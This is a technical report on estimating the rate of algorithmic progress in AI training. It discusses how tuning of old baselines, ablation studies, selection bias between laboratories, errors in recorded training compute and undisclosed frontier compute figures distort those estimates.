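| Rebuilt 1989 network | 82 |
| Newer loss function | 87 |
| Newer optimiser | 72 |
| Shifting the training images by up to a pixel | 43 |
| Dropout (switching off random parts of the network during training) and a newer activation function | 32 |

That is about 60% fewer errors, with almost four times as much training. Someone in 1989 could have thought of shifting the images, but most of the other changes came from later research. The result is better evidence of progress in training methods than of careless tuning in 1989.

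### One setting can hide an old method's strength

The comparison between two optimisers, stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and Adam, is closer to a case of tuning alone. SGD applies one learning rate to all parameters, while Adam adapts the step size for each one. Adam became standard for language Transformers, and some researchers had reported that SGD couldn't train them at all.

Srećković, Geiping and Orvieto (2025), in *Is your batch size the problem?*, trained a 160-million-parameter Transformer on 1.3 billion tokens with SGD and with Adam, tuning the learning rate and momentum (how much each step carries over from earlier ones). SGD roughly matched Adam at a batch size of 64 sequences but was far worse at 1,024. In long runs with very small batches, SGD slightly outperformed Adam on models with 410 million and 1 billion parameters.

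With a fixed amount of text, a batch 16 times larger means 16 times fewer steps. Adam compensates by making more progress per step when the batch is large. SGD mostly doesn't, so it needs more steps with smaller batches.

Measured in FLOP, Adam may save almost nothing over well-tuned SGD with small batches. Someone could have tuned SGD this well years earlier without inventing anything, so SGD is a good example of an undertuned baseline. But small batches use large clusters of chips inefficiently, and Adam helps make training on thousands of chips practical.

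### How Hernandez and Brown set up their reruns

The 44x gain in image classification depends on reruns with little tuning. Hernandez and Brown mostly kept the public code's suggested settings. They checked those settings only on ResNet-18, by varying the learning rate and how quickly it fell.

The one setting they changed was the learning rate schedule, which they made smoother for every model except AlexNet. This often raised the measured efficiency by 2x to 4x. The standard schedule cut the learning rate tenfold after every 30 passes, and many models reached AlexNet's accuracy on exactly the 31st pass, just after the first cut.

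If AlexNet had benefited as much, the total gain would have been 11x to 22x, or 1.4x to 1.6x per year instead of 1.7x. AlexNet would probably have benefited less, because the target was its own final accuracy, and smoothing made little difference to final accuracy in the other models.

Other choices pushed the estimate down. Only AlexNet's developers had optimised their model for that level of accuracy, and the newer models could probably have reached it sooner if tuned for it. The rerun AlexNet also started from better initial values than the original. Hernandez and Brown emphasise these reasons to think 44x is too low, but the effect of the schedule shows that tuning could have biased the result in either direction.

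### Why the gains from single changes don't multiply

In an ablation experiment, researchers replace one part of a finished system and measure how much worse it gets. Gundlach and colleagues did this with a modern Transformer of 3.6 million parameters, comparing the compute each version needed to reach the same loss.

| Newer choice | Older choice | Compute saved |
|---|---|---|
| Normalising signals before each layer's main operation | Normalising them afterwards | 1.87x |
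| AdamW (a version of Adam) | SGD, with settings based on the study by Srećković and colleagues | 1.67x |
| Rotary encoding of word positions | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44x |
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU | 1.17x |
| RMSNorm (a simpler normalisation) | LayerNorm | 1.09x |
| Best learning-rate schedule | Other common schedules | under 1.05x |

Multiplying the relevant figures predicts that the modern Transformer is 3.55x as efficient as a "retro" version, which lacks these refinements but keeps AdamW. The measured gain was 1.33x. With the switch from LSTMs included, the prediction was 21.7x and the measured gain was 7.9x. Both predictions are too high by a factor of about 2.7, so nearly all the excess in the second comes from the refinements to the Transformer.

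The excess may also be smaller than it looks, because the 1.33x comes from lines fitted to models of many sizes, while the single-change figures come from models of one size. Using individual training curves, Gundlach and colleagues get 2.7x for the refinements together, and the prediction of 3.55x is only about 1.3 times that figure.

They explain the excess with an analogy to cars. A Model T engine might run worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T, because the other parts don't suit it. Someone who swapped one part at a time would then overestimate how much each invention had contributed. A toy example with two changes, A and B, shows the arithmetic:

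| System | Compute needed |
|---|---|
| Old method | 2.5 |
| Old method with A only | 2 |
| Old method with B only | 2 |
| New method, with both | 1 |

Removing either A or B from the new method doubles the compute needed, so multiplying the two effects predicts a total gain of 4x. Adding either one to the old method reduces the compute needed by a factor of 1.25, which predicts a total gain of about 1.6x. The true gain is 2.5x. If A and B did the same job, removing one would increase compute only slightly because the other would still do that job, and the ablations would underestimate the total gain.

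Real systems show the same kind of dependence. When Bello and colleagues added dropout to ResNet-200, accuracy fell by 0.3 points. It then rose by 1.5 points when they reduced weight decay, another form of regularisation. The two together had been too strong. Hernandez and Brown tried to train a ShuffleNet without batch normalisation, which rescales signals inside the network, and it didn't learn at all. Taken literally, that result would give batch normalisation an infinite gain, although the network's total gain over AlexNet was about 25x.

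Tuning probably plays a part too. For each ablation, Gundlach and colleagues tried at least three learning rates but otherwise kept settings that suited the modern Transformer, so some of the measured loss may come from poor settings for the older component.

### How much better settings could help the LSTM

Gundlach and colleagues warn that they may have missed much better hyperparameters, particularly for LSTMs. Using those settings could shrink the gaps they measured or even change how the gaps grow with scale.

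They took most of their LSTM settings from Melis and colleagues, who had trained networks on many passes through small texts. One of those settings, dropout, worked badly on web text, and removing it lowered the loss of a small LSTM from 6.5 to 5.9. On their fitted line for LSTMs, that improvement is equivalent to using roughly 8x the compute, about as much as the whole 7.9x gap between the LSTM and the modern Transformer. They corrected the dropout setting but didn't search the batch size or most other settings in the same way.

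If further tuning made LSTMs twice as efficient at every scale, the estimated total gain from 2012 to 2023 would halve, but the annual factor would only fall from 2.1x to about 2.0x. Tuning that helped larger LSTMs more would change the estimate more, because most of the total gain comes from extrapolating to large compute budgets.

### Whether better tuning is itself progress

Retuning the old baselines arguably leaves out real progress. Developers in 2014 didn't know the settings that Melis and colleagues found three years later, and finding them was research. A rule for choosing the learning rate at each model size saves compute just as a better network design does, and anyone can reuse it.

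Some inventions also help mainly by making tuning easier. Srećković and colleagues cite research in which Adam-like optimisers worked well over a wide range of settings, while SGD needed careful tuning. The usual measure leaves out this benefit because it covers only the final run. If SGD needs 20 full-sized trial runs before the final run and Adam needs 5, the totals are 21 and 6 runs, a 3.5x difference even if the final runs are equally efficient.

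The objection is right for catch-up progress, where it doesn't matter whether a saving comes from a new design or a better setting. It's weaker when someone uses the rate to judge how valuable new designs are or to predict future progress. Tuning can only recover the efficiency lost to bad settings, so the gains from fixing neglected settings may not recur.

### A fair protocol

A fair comparison starts with the same tuning budget for each method, fixed in advance and measured in FLOP rather than number of trials. Melis and colleagues similarly suggest "leagues" with set computational budgets. Equal budgets still favour the newer method if the search starts from today's defaults, which reflect years of work on Transformers. When tuning the older method, the search should therefore cover a wider range, including batch size and regularisation, and extend beyond that range if the best value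 lies at its edge.

Researchers should choose settings on separate data from the final test, as Bello and colleagues did by holding back 2% of the training images. They should also repeat the final runs with different random starting points. When Wightman and colleagues trained ResNet-50 from 100 different starting points with identical settings, its accuracy ranged from 79.5% to 80.0%.

The tuning has to cover several model sizes, because the best settings change with scale. Gundlach and colleagues tested eight learning rates at each of 11 sizes and fitted a curve through the best ones. However, each test used only 5% of the recommended amount of text, and the best rate for a short run may not suit a long one. A few full-length searches at the largest size that the available compute allows would check this. If the comparison is at a fixed capability level, researchers should also choose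 settings that reach that level with little compute, rather than settings that give the best final score.

A comparison should include the old method's results at its original settings, after retuning with techniques from its own time, and, if possible, with modern training. For the LSTM on Penn Treebank, the published 78.4 would be the first result and the 58.3 from Melis and colleagues the third. The second is missing because none of these studies retuned the 2014 LSTM using only what researchers knew in 2014.

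## When better laboratories also choose different amounts of compute

Most published rates of algorithmic progress come from equations fitted to models whose developers chose their own training budgets. These equations count as algorithmic progress any improvement that extra compute doesn't explain. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, compare this remainder to productivity growth, which economists calculate the same way. An equation that overstates the effect of compute therefore understates algorithmic progress, and vice versa.

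The equation in the 2024 study by Ho and colleagues makes the quality of methods depend only on the date, so all laboratories have equally good methods at any given time. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, objects that this would rule out Anthropic having better algorithms than xAI, or xAI having better ones than academic groups. If such differences were unrelated to budgets, they would only add noise. But a laboratory can test its methods in small experiments before deciding how large a run to pay for, so the quality of methods and the size of budgets are probably related.

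### How the credit gets misplaced

Suppose, as in the earlier toy dataset, that scores rise by 10 points for each tenfold increase in compute and by 5 points per year, which makes the true annual factor 3.2x. One of two laboratories has better methods, worth 4 extra points or 2.5x the compute. Both laboratories' budgets grow tenfold between year 1 and year 2. The table compares the case where the better laboratory has the larger budget with the case where it has the smaller one.

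| | Better laboratory spends more | Better laboratory spends less |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1 score, 10^20 FLOP | 40 | 44 |
| Year 1 score, 10^21 FLOP | 54 | 50 |
| Year 2 score, 10^21 FLOP | 55 | 59 |
| Year 2 score, 10^22 FLOP | 69 | 65 |
| Fitted points per tenfold compute | 14 | 6 |
| Fitted points per year | 1 | 9 |
| Estimated annual factor | 1.2x | 32x |

In both worlds, each laboratory's score rises by 15 points from one year to the next. The regression estimates how much of that rise came from compute by comparing the two laboratories within a year. When the better laboratory uses more compute, the estimate is 14 points instead of the true 10, which leaves only 1 point for progress. When the better laboratory uses less, the estimate is 6 points, which leaves 9 for progress.

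### The formula for the bias

To keep the mathematics simple, Whitfill ignores the irreducible loss and considers only dataset size, D. (The same argument works for the number of parameters.) The true relationship is then

ln(loss) = constant − β × ln D − β_year × year − β × ε

Here β is the scaling exponent for data, and β_year is the yearly fall in ln(loss) due to better methods. The last term, ε, is how much better or worse a laboratory's methods are than the trend for that date. The true rate of progress, g, is β_year/β. Fitting the equation without ε gives the wrong exponent whenever ε and ln D are correlated.

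Let L be the fitted exponent divided by the true one (this L is a ratio, not the loss), and let G be the yearly growth of ln D. The regression still gets the total yearly fall in ln(loss) right, because ε has no trend over time by definition. That total is β(g + G). The regression credits βLG of it to growing datasets and the rest, β(g + G − LG), to the passage of time. Dividing the rest by the fitted exponent, βL, gives

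estimated rate = (g + (1 − L) × G) / L

The same formula works for training compute if G is the yearly growth of its logarithm. In annual factors, if the true factor is a and compute grows by a factor of c per year, the estimate is (a × c)^(1/L) / c. For example, if the true factor is 3x and compute grows 4x per year, an L of 1.2 gives an estimate of 12^(1/1.2)/4, or 2.0x. An L of 0.8 gives 12^(1/0.8)/4, or 5.6x. If L were about 1.8, the estimate would be 1x, which means no progress.

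The error is larger when budgets grow over time. If budgets had stayed flat, an L of 0.8 would have raised the estimate from 3x to only 3.9x. The error is also larger when budgets vary little among models from the same year, because the same correlation between quality and budget then shifts the fitted exponent more.

Whitfill's theorem gives the direction of the bias, assuming that datasets have grown, more data helps and methods have improved. The fit understates progress if laboratories with better methods use more data, and overstates it if they use less. The theorem fails only if the negative relationship between quality of methods and amount of data is so strong that extra data appears useless or harmful, which would make L zero or negative.

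### Which direction is more likely

Whitfill doesn't settle on whether the correlation is positive or negative. A company with the largest datasets probably also has strong data engineering, and good engineers tend to know good algorithms, which would make the correlation positive. The correlation is probably also positive in samples that mix academic groups with leading companies, since academics tend to have smaller budgets and less access to unpublished methods.

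To show how the correlation could be negative, Whitfill imagines Anthropic and xAI competing to release the best product. If Anthropic cared only about winning and its algorithms were good enough to win with a modest dataset, it would have no reason to use a larger one. xAI would need a huge dataset to keep up. Scher's critic similarly explained the large budgets behind Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3. Selective publication can also produce a negative correlation, as in the earlier toy dataset of twelve models.

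Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, analysed 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, using scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of broad knowledge and reasoning. After allowing for compute and release period, they estimate that Microsoft used compute about 60 times as efficiently as small developers did, while DeepSeek used it only 2.3 times as efficiently. Among models from the same developer, those at the 90th percentile of efficiency were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th.

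The assumption that laboratories are equally good is therefore badly wrong, at least for this test. The direction of the resulting bias is much less clear. Developers of larger models seemed less efficient, which would mean that standard fits overstate progress, but the result wasn't statistically significant. The result also depends on the regression's estimate of how much compute helps. If that estimate is too high, developers of large models will look inefficient even when they aren't.

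### How large the bias could be

Whitfill ran a simulation with the real dataset sizes and dates from Ho and colleagues but artificial losses. The true exponent was 0.37 and the true rate was 45% per year, about half of what the 2024 study found for data. Whitfill then added differences in quality between models, with a standard deviation equal to half the average progress since the reference year, and ran the simulation 1,000 times for each of several correlations between quality and dataset size.

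The percentages are rates in log units, so 45% means an annual factor of e^0.45, or 1.6x. The last column gives the values of L that the formula implies.

| Correlation between quality and dataset size | Estimated rate | Annual factor | L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16.5% | 1.2x | 1.26 |
| 0 (true rate) | 45% | 1.6x | 1 |
| −0.5 | 93% | 2.5x | 0.74 |

These results fit the formula if datasets grew by about 2.6x per year, or a G of 0.95.

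Whitfill warns against taking the exact sizes seriously, because they depend on how much quality varies. Under the formula, doubling the variation in quality would make L about 1.5 or 0.5. A correlation of 0.5 would then reduce estimated progress to nothing, and a correlation of −0.5 would raise the estimate from the true 1.6x to almost 7x.

### The claim that the 2024 study overstates progress ninefold

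Whitfill also roughly estimates the actual size of the bias. Experiments that keep the algorithm fixed can't have this selection bias, and Whitfill cites two studies that put the exponent for data at around 0.37. The 2024 study's fit gives 0.04. Since the rate of progress is β_year divided by β, an exponent nine times too small would make the rate nine times too high.

The factor of nine applies to the rate in log units, so it would reduce the study's estimate from 2.7x per year to about 1.1x, which is hardly any progress. In an essay for Epoch AI, Ho concedes that the assumption of equal quality is "clearly false" and calls Whitfill's point "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

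But the ninefold figure corrects only the exponent, and the formula shows that selection also changes β_year. If the fit underestimates the effect of growing datasets, it attributes the rest of their effect to the passage of time, so β_year comes out too high.

The fitted values for data were 0.036 for β_year and 0.040 for β, a rate of 0.9 per year in log units. With a true exponent of 0.37, L is 0.04/0.37, or about 0.11. Rearranging the formula gives the true rate:

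g = L × (estimated rate + G) − G = 0.11 × (0.9 + 0.95) − 0.95 ≈ −0.75

Taken literally, this means that methods got worse, so laboratories needed about twice as much data each year to reach the same loss. The implied rate of progress is positive only if datasets grew by less than about 12% per year, but they seem to have grown by about 160% per year.

An L of 0.11 also requires an extraordinary relationship between quality and data. Among models from the same year, those trained on ten times as much data would need to have methods almost eight times less efficient on average. Laboratories might make up for weak methods with extra data to some extent, but hardly to that extent. The calculation uses Whitfill's simplified equation, so the exact −0.75 means little. Still, selection alone probably doesn't explain the gap between 0.37 and 0.04, which means the gap can't tell us how much selection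 there is. (Whitfill calls the ninefold figure "very much a first-pass argument" and says that the exponents could differ for many other reasons.)

### Other reasons for the low exponent

Ho and colleagues noticed the gap and suggested that it came from the range of compute in their data. About 80% of their models with known training compute used between 4 × 10^17 and 10^22 FLOP. In most of that range, the scaling laws published by OpenAI in 2020 and DeepMind in 2022 have similar slopes despite very different exponents, so the data can't easily distinguish between the two laws.

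In the 2024 study's fit, loss falls roughly as the 0.05 power of compute, which is close to the 0.048 that Kaplan and colleagues reported in 2020 from their own training runs. So a low exponent can appear in experiments where selection plays no part.

A likely reason is that the 2020 law and the main equation in the 2024 study both leave out the irreducible loss. Suppose the irreducible loss is 1.9 and the part that depends on data is 1.0. With an exponent of 0.37, ten times as much data cuts that part to 0.43, so the total falls from 2.9 to 2.33. A power law fitted to the total would have an exponent of about 0.10. If the part that depends on data starts at 0.4, the fitted exponent is only about 0.05.

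Ho and colleagues give this explanation little weight, because adding an irreducible loss to their equation hardly changed the exponents. But they estimated that loss to be almost exactly zero on WikiText-103 and close to zero on the other two tests, which isn't plausible for ordinary text. Their check is therefore weak evidence about how a realistic value would affect the exponents.

If omitting the irreducible loss is the main cause, the estimated rate may still be roughly right. The omission shrinks β and β_year by about the same proportion, so their ratio changes little.

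Two other results also give reason to doubt the ninefold figure. Controlled experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, which avoid this kind of selection, imply a little over 2x per year at large budgets, although that estimate depends on a long extrapolation. Whitfill later estimated about 3.5x per year with Snodin and Becker, and they described this as consistent with the 2024 study.

Some selection bias probably remains, in an unknown direction. If budgets grew 4x per year and selection made the fitted exponent 20% off, the study's 2.7x would correspond to a true rate of 1.7x if L is 0.8, or 4.3x if L is 1.2. The published interval of 1.8x to 6.3x doesn't account for this bias, because collecting more models of the same kind wouldn't remove it.

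### Ways to reduce the problem

Whitfill recommends experiments in which researchers set each method's compute budget, so a laboratory's quality can't influence its compute. Outsiders can rarely afford these at large scale, but AI companies could publish results from their own tests. Cunningham and colleagues ask the companies for estimates of algorithmic efficiency at several scales. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experimental compute. That would be expensive and would show how research inputs affect discoveries, rather than how much a larger training run improves a model.

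An easier option is to estimate the value of compute within one family of models that the developer trained at several sizes with the same recipe. Whitfill and colleagues did this with Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. They compared training compute with METR's time horizon, which they measured directly for Llama and inferred from benchmark scores for Qwen. They fitted a single slope to 30 data points, with a separate constant for each combination of family and benchmark, so differences in quality between the families couldn't affect the slope. The slope explained 91% of the variation that remained after accounting for the constants.

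Even within a family, models sometimes differ in more than compute. Meta trained all sizes of Llama 3.1 on the same text, so the largest model had much less data per parameter than the smallest. After the team adjusted for this, the slope explained 95%. Ho and colleagues also used slopes within families in their 2025 paper. The main weakness of this approach is that it uses a few openly released families to represent everyone else's methods.

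Mertens and colleagues use more of the data by giving each major developer its own constant, which accounts for lasting differences in quality between those companies. They find that shared progress cut the compute needed for a given score by 7.5x between the first and last periods of their data, or roughly 3.5x per year, since the midpoints of those periods are about 1.6 years apart. When they include only the 122 models from major developers, the coefficients imply a total gain of 2.2x, which isn't statistically distinguishable from no gain.

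Giving each company its own constant doesn't correct for differences among that company's models. If a company uses its best training recipe only for its largest run, the fit will still overestimate the effect of compute. The constants can also hide real progress, because when a new company enters with better methods, the regression counts the improvement as that company's advantage instead of shared progress.

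Whitfill also suggests looking for an outside event that changed some laboratories' compute but not their methods (economists call this an instrument). Suppose late chip deliveries halve the compute of some laboratories, chosen more or less by chance, and their models score 3 points lower than those of the others. Halving is about 0.3 of a tenfold change on a logarithmic scale, so a tenfold change in compute changes the score by about 10 points, regardless of how good each laboratory's methods are.

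Whitfill doesn't name a real event that would work. Export restrictions on chips affect how much compute a laboratory has, but they could also change its quality, because a shortage of chips gives it more reason to look for efficient methods. Even a well-chosen event would probably give a very imprecise estimate, because few laboratories train leading models.

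## Errors in the training compute recorded for past models

Fitted rates of algorithmic progress depend on training compute figures that outsiders often have to reconstruct. Most recent studies use Epoch AI's database, which covers 3,731 models. It has a training compute figure for 1,429 of them, or 38%, and many of those figures are estimates.

### Two ways to reconstruct a training run

Epoch AI's *Estimation*, part of the database's documentation, describes two main methods of estimating training compute. One is to count operations. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Total training compute is therefore about 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, counting a token again each time the model sees it.

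The other method multiplies the number of chips by the training time, the chips' peak speed and their utilisation, which is the share of peak speed that goes into useful work. Utilisation is typically 30% to 50% in large runs, but the database has a figure for only 63 models. Epoch AI therefore prefers to count operations when it knows enough about the model.

Meta's Llama 2 70B is one of the best-documented models, so both methods work:

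| Method | Calculation | Result (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Counting operations | 6 × 70 billion parameters × 2 trillion tokens | 8.4 × 10^23 |
| Hardware, 40% utilisation | 1.72 million chip-hours at a peak of 312 trillion operations per second | 7.7 × 10^23 |
| Hardware, 30% utilisation | Same | 5.8 × 10^23 |
| Hardware, 50% utilisation | Same | 9.7 × 10^23 |

The first two results differ by only 9%, but the 40% is an assumption. (The record also lists a utilisation of 41.9%. That looks like a figure someone worked back from the compute estimate, so it isn't an independent check.)

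Compute is harder to estimate for other models. For MedBERT, a medical language model, the published details include a week of training on one chip but not the number format, which leaves a fourfold uncertainty. The 6 × N × D shortcut can also introduce error. For the original Transformer of 2017, Epoch AI's layer-by-layer count gives 7.0 × 10^18 FLOP. The shortcut gives 9.6 × 10^18, because over a quarter of the 213 million parameters belong to tables that convert words into numbers and need almost no arithmetic. Such tables often make up a larger share of small models, so the shortcut can exaggerate the compute of older models, which tend to be smaller, and therefore exaggerate the progress made since.

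### How large Epoch AI thinks the errors are

Epoch AI gives each record a confidence grade. Since June 2024, according to its *Changelog*, each grade has represented a 90% interval, so the true value should fall outside the range for about one record in ten. The third column shows the standard deviation each interval implies if the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale.

| Grade | 90% interval | Typical error | Example |
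|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | Within 3x either way | 2x | Llama 2 70B |
| Likely | Within 10x | 4x | MedBERT |
| Speculative | Within 31x | 8x | GPT-4 |

The grade describes the least certain of three figures (compute, parameters and dataset size), so the compute figure is sometimes better than its grade.

Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-4's training compute relies on secondhand reports of the hardware and training time. Yet GPT-4 is the first model on four of the lines in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, whose main result was meant to include only records graded Confident or Likely. GPT-4's grade has presumably changed at some point. A threefold error in its compute could change the rate at level 20, the best-supported line, by a factor of up to roughly 1.6.

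### Why random error makes progress look faster

Random errors in recorded compute don't cancel out in a regression on compute. Suppose, as in the earlier toy examples, that a tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points and a year adds 5 (a true annual factor of 3.2x). Four models come out in year 1, and the database records compute 1.8x too high for two of them and 1.8x too low for the other two.

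| True compute (FLOP) | Recorded compute (FLOP) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 5.6 × 10^19 | 40 |
| 10^20 | 1.8 × 10^20 | 40 |
| 10^21 | 5.6 × 10^20 | 50 |
| 10^21 | 1.8 × 10^21 | 50 |

The errors make the recorded budgets more spread out than the true ones but leave the scores unchanged, so the regression finds that a tenfold increase in compute adds 8 points instead of 10. In year 2, four more models use ten times as much compute, recorded with the same errors, and score 15 points higher. The regression attributes 8 of those points to compute and the other 7 to the passage of time, so the estimated annual factor is 10^(7/8), or 7.5x.

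If V is the variance of true log compute after removing its trend over time, and S is the variance of the errors, the fitted exponent is V/(V + S) times the true one. This ratio is the L in the bias formula derived from Whitfill's note. A model whose compute is recorded too high looks like one with poor methods and a large budget, so random error has the same effect as a negative correlation between quality and budget. If S is a quarter of V, L is 0.8. With a true rate of 3x and budgets growing 4.1x a year, the estimate is then (3 × 4.1)^(1/0.8)/4.1, or about 5.6x.

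The severity of this problem depends on how much compute budgets vary among models of the same age. The next table applies the formula to the same true rate of 3x, assuming the typical errors for each grade are accurate.

| Typical spread of budgets at one date | Estimate if all records are Confident | Estimate if all records are Likely |
|---|---|---|
| 32x | 3.3x | 4.5x |
| 10x | 3.7x | 7.6x |
| 3.2x | 7.0x | about 120x |

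Random error is therefore a minor problem for a dataset ranging from academic models to the largest commercial ones, though such a mixture brings back the problem of unequal methods. It can ruin a fit to leading models alone, because they were trained with similar amounts of compute.

These figures are based on the assumptions that capability is linear in log compute, that the release dates are right, and that the errors are unrelated to true compute, date or the quality of a developer's methods. Another assumption is that recorded compute equals true compute plus noise, which isn't always the case. If Epoch AI knew each model's chip-hours exactly but assumed 40% utilisation for all of them, true compute would vary more than recorded compute. Errors of this kind, called Berkson errors, don't flatten the fitted effect of compute. The database probably contains both kinds of error, so the real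 bias is likely to be smaller than in the table.

Fixed-level comparisons go wrong for a different reason: keeping only the models with the lowest recorded compute favours those whose compute is recorded too low. If ten models with the same true compute reach a level over a year, the lowest recorded figure will on average be 2.8x too low with errors typical of Confident records, and 8.6x too low with errors typical of Likely records. Either error could look like a year of rapid progress when there was none.

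This happened in early versions of Scher's analysis, which gave rates of around 200x per year. The cause was a couple of outliers whose database entries Scher now considers wrong, including Qwen-3-Omni-30B-A3B and Aya Expanse 8B. The 2025 paper by Ho and colleagues may have a milder case of the same problem. They estimated 6x per year for the most capable models at each date, but 9x for the models that did best given their compute. The second group tends to include models whose recorded compute is too low.

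### Errors that differ between old and new models

Collecting more models reduces random scatter, but it doesn't help if the errors in old records differ systematically from those in new ones.

**Repeated passes.** For their main result in 2024, Ho and colleagues measured training data by the size of the dataset, so a model that read its text 40 times counted the same as one that read it once. Early models often trained only on a small benchmark text, typically with many passes. If the dataset size goes into 6 × N × D, their compute comes out too low and progress looks too slow. An appendix to the study shows what happens when D counts every token seen:

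| Measure of training data | Doubling time (months) | Annual factor | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset size | 8.4 | 2.7x | 1.8x to 6.3x |
| Tokens seen, leaving out models with an unknown number of passes | 3.5 | 11x | 1.5x to 380x |
| Tokens seen, assuming one pass where the number is unknown | 9.1 | 2.5x | 1.6x to 5.7x |

Ho and colleagues call these results broadly consistent. The intervals overlap, but the central estimate moves from 2.7x to 11x, which is not reassuring. It's unclear how much of the change comes from counting passes, because the second row also drops around 90 models. The third row keeps them but assumes a single pass for each, which brings back the original error for any older models in that group. Newer models can have the problem too. GPT-4 was reportedly trained with two passes over its text and four over its code, and counting only one would make progress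 look too fast.

**Sparse models counted as dense.** In a mixture-of-experts model, only the parameters active for a given token should count toward N in 6 × N × D. Qwen3-30B-A3B has about 30 billion parameters but uses about 3 billion at a time. Using all 30 billion would overstate its compute about tenfold and erase nearly all of its compute saving over Qwen2.5-72B. Since sparse models are mostly recent, this mistake makes progress look too slow. Epoch AI's instructions are to count only active experts, but that requires the developer to have published the number.

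Omitting the compute used for post-training and synthetic data has the opposite effect, because newer models use more of both. Epoch AI says in *Three Issues Undermining Compute-Based AI Policies* that its totals include post-training but not the compute used to generate synthetic data. But its database has a separate fine-tuning figure for only 7% of models, and Scher found that the totals generally covered only pre-training.

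Scher thought the missing post-training compute was less than 10% of pre-training compute for the vast majority of models in the analysis. In some cases the share is larger. Reinforcement learning for DeepSeek's R1-Zero took a fifth as much compute as pre-training its base model, and raised its score on a mathematics competition from 10% to 71%. For Microsoft's phi-4, an extreme case, generating synthetic data took about 25% as much compute as pre-training, not counting the compute used to train the model that generated the data.

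If the missing share stayed constant, it wouldn't affect the estimated rate of progress. But in 2025 Epoch AI estimated that compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months. If the uncounted part grew from nothing to half of the true total over two years, an apparent rate of 3x per year would really be 2.1x. Uncounted reasoning training is probably the most serious of these errors for estimates that cover reasoning models, and it is hard to correct because developers publish so few figures.

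**Release dates.** Epoch AI dates a model by its publication, announcement or release, which may come months after training ended. This distorts the estimated rate of progress if the delay differs between models. Suppose two models finish training 24 months apart, and the second needs 9x less compute for the same performance, a true rate of 3x per year. If the first is released nine months after training and the second three months after, the recorded gap is 18 months and the rate appears to be 4.3x per year. If the delays are reversed, the recorded gap is 30 months and the rate appears to be 2.4x.

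For fixed-level comparisons, the first case seems more likely. The first model to reach a level is a frontier model, and its developer may test it for months before release, while a small follow-up model can come out quickly. Random errors in dates would tend to hide progress instead. When Epoch AI knows only the year, it enters 1 July, which matters little for a trend over a decade but a lot for one over eight months.

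### Correcting for the errors

The best remedy is for developers to publish their compute figures. Epoch AI asks researchers to do this routinely in *Please Report Your Compute*, partly so that others can separate the effects of scale from those of new algorithms. Researchers who analyze past models have to allow for errors in the recorded figures.

One way to handle these errors is to fit an equation that treats each model's true compute as unknown. Each recorded figure then gives a range of plausible values, which is wider when the confidence grade is lower, so doubtful records count for less. Another way is to estimate the effect of compute within model families, where an error shared by all sizes cancels out. The result still depends heavily on which family is used. In the 2025 paper, estimated progress is 4x per year using the Llama 2 models and 20x using the Llama 3.1 models, whose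 scores rose less with compute.

Simulation can also help, but it's easy to misuse. A researcher might add plausible random errors to the recorded figures, refit the equation many times and report the spread of results. But the recorded figures already contain errors, so adding more pushes the estimates further from the true value. In the earlier example, where a true 3x was estimated as 5.6x, the simulated estimates would centre on about 10.5x.

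The right way to use added error is to see how the estimate changes as the error grows, then work backwards to what it would be with no error. Here, adding as much error as the data already contained multiplies the estimate by 1.87, and adding the same amount again multiplies it by another 1.87. Removing the original error therefore means dividing 5.6x by 1.87, which gives back 3x. Statisticians call this simulation extrapolation. Its accuracy depends on how well the researcher knows the size of the original errors.

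The simplest check is to drop the doubtful records. Scher's results for three sets of records show that this can also change the estimate for other reasons:

| Records included | Median rate | Weighted mean | Rate at level 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 70x | 55x | 8.6x |
| Confident and Likely | 16x | 57x | 8.6x |
| Confident only | 13x | 47x | 40x |

The median falls sharply at the first step, mainly because Grok 4 drops out of the highest levels. At level 20, the rate jumps at the second step because GPT-4 drops out, leaving a line that covers 12 months instead of 28. So using only the cleanest records doesn't necessarily give the most reliable rate, and a researcher who excludes the others should also report how the dates and starting models changed.

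## Estimating progress when the leading models' compute is secret

Outsiders need at least some published details to reconstruct a training run, and the leading companies have largely stopped providing them. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training times for several of the most compute-intensive models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores AI companies on how much they disclose, found that the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Training compute was among the subjects companies were most secretive about.

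### How much is missing

The table sorts some of the most capable models by what Epoch AI's lists contain about their training compute.

| Year | Developer published enough to calculate it | Outside estimate | No estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o | o1 |
| 2025 | None | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.5, GPT-5, Grok 3, Grok 4 | o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 |
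| 2026, to May | None | None | Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5, Muse Spark |

In a May 2026 list, the most capable model for which Epoch AI gives a compute figure is GPT-5, released in August 2025. It scores 150 on the ECI, while GPT-5.5 Pro, which has no compute figure, scores 159. Even some recent open-weight models, such as Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5, have no figure, presumably because downloading a model reveals its size but not how much text its developer trained it on. Until Anthropic and OpenAI released some figures in late 2026, outsiders had little other information.

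Some outside estimates are also useless for measuring progress, because Epoch AI inferred them from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fitted an S-shaped curve to the scores of models with known compute, then read off the compute that matched the score of the model whose compute was secret. It then took the median across benchmarks. Epoch AI estimated the compute of Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro this way.

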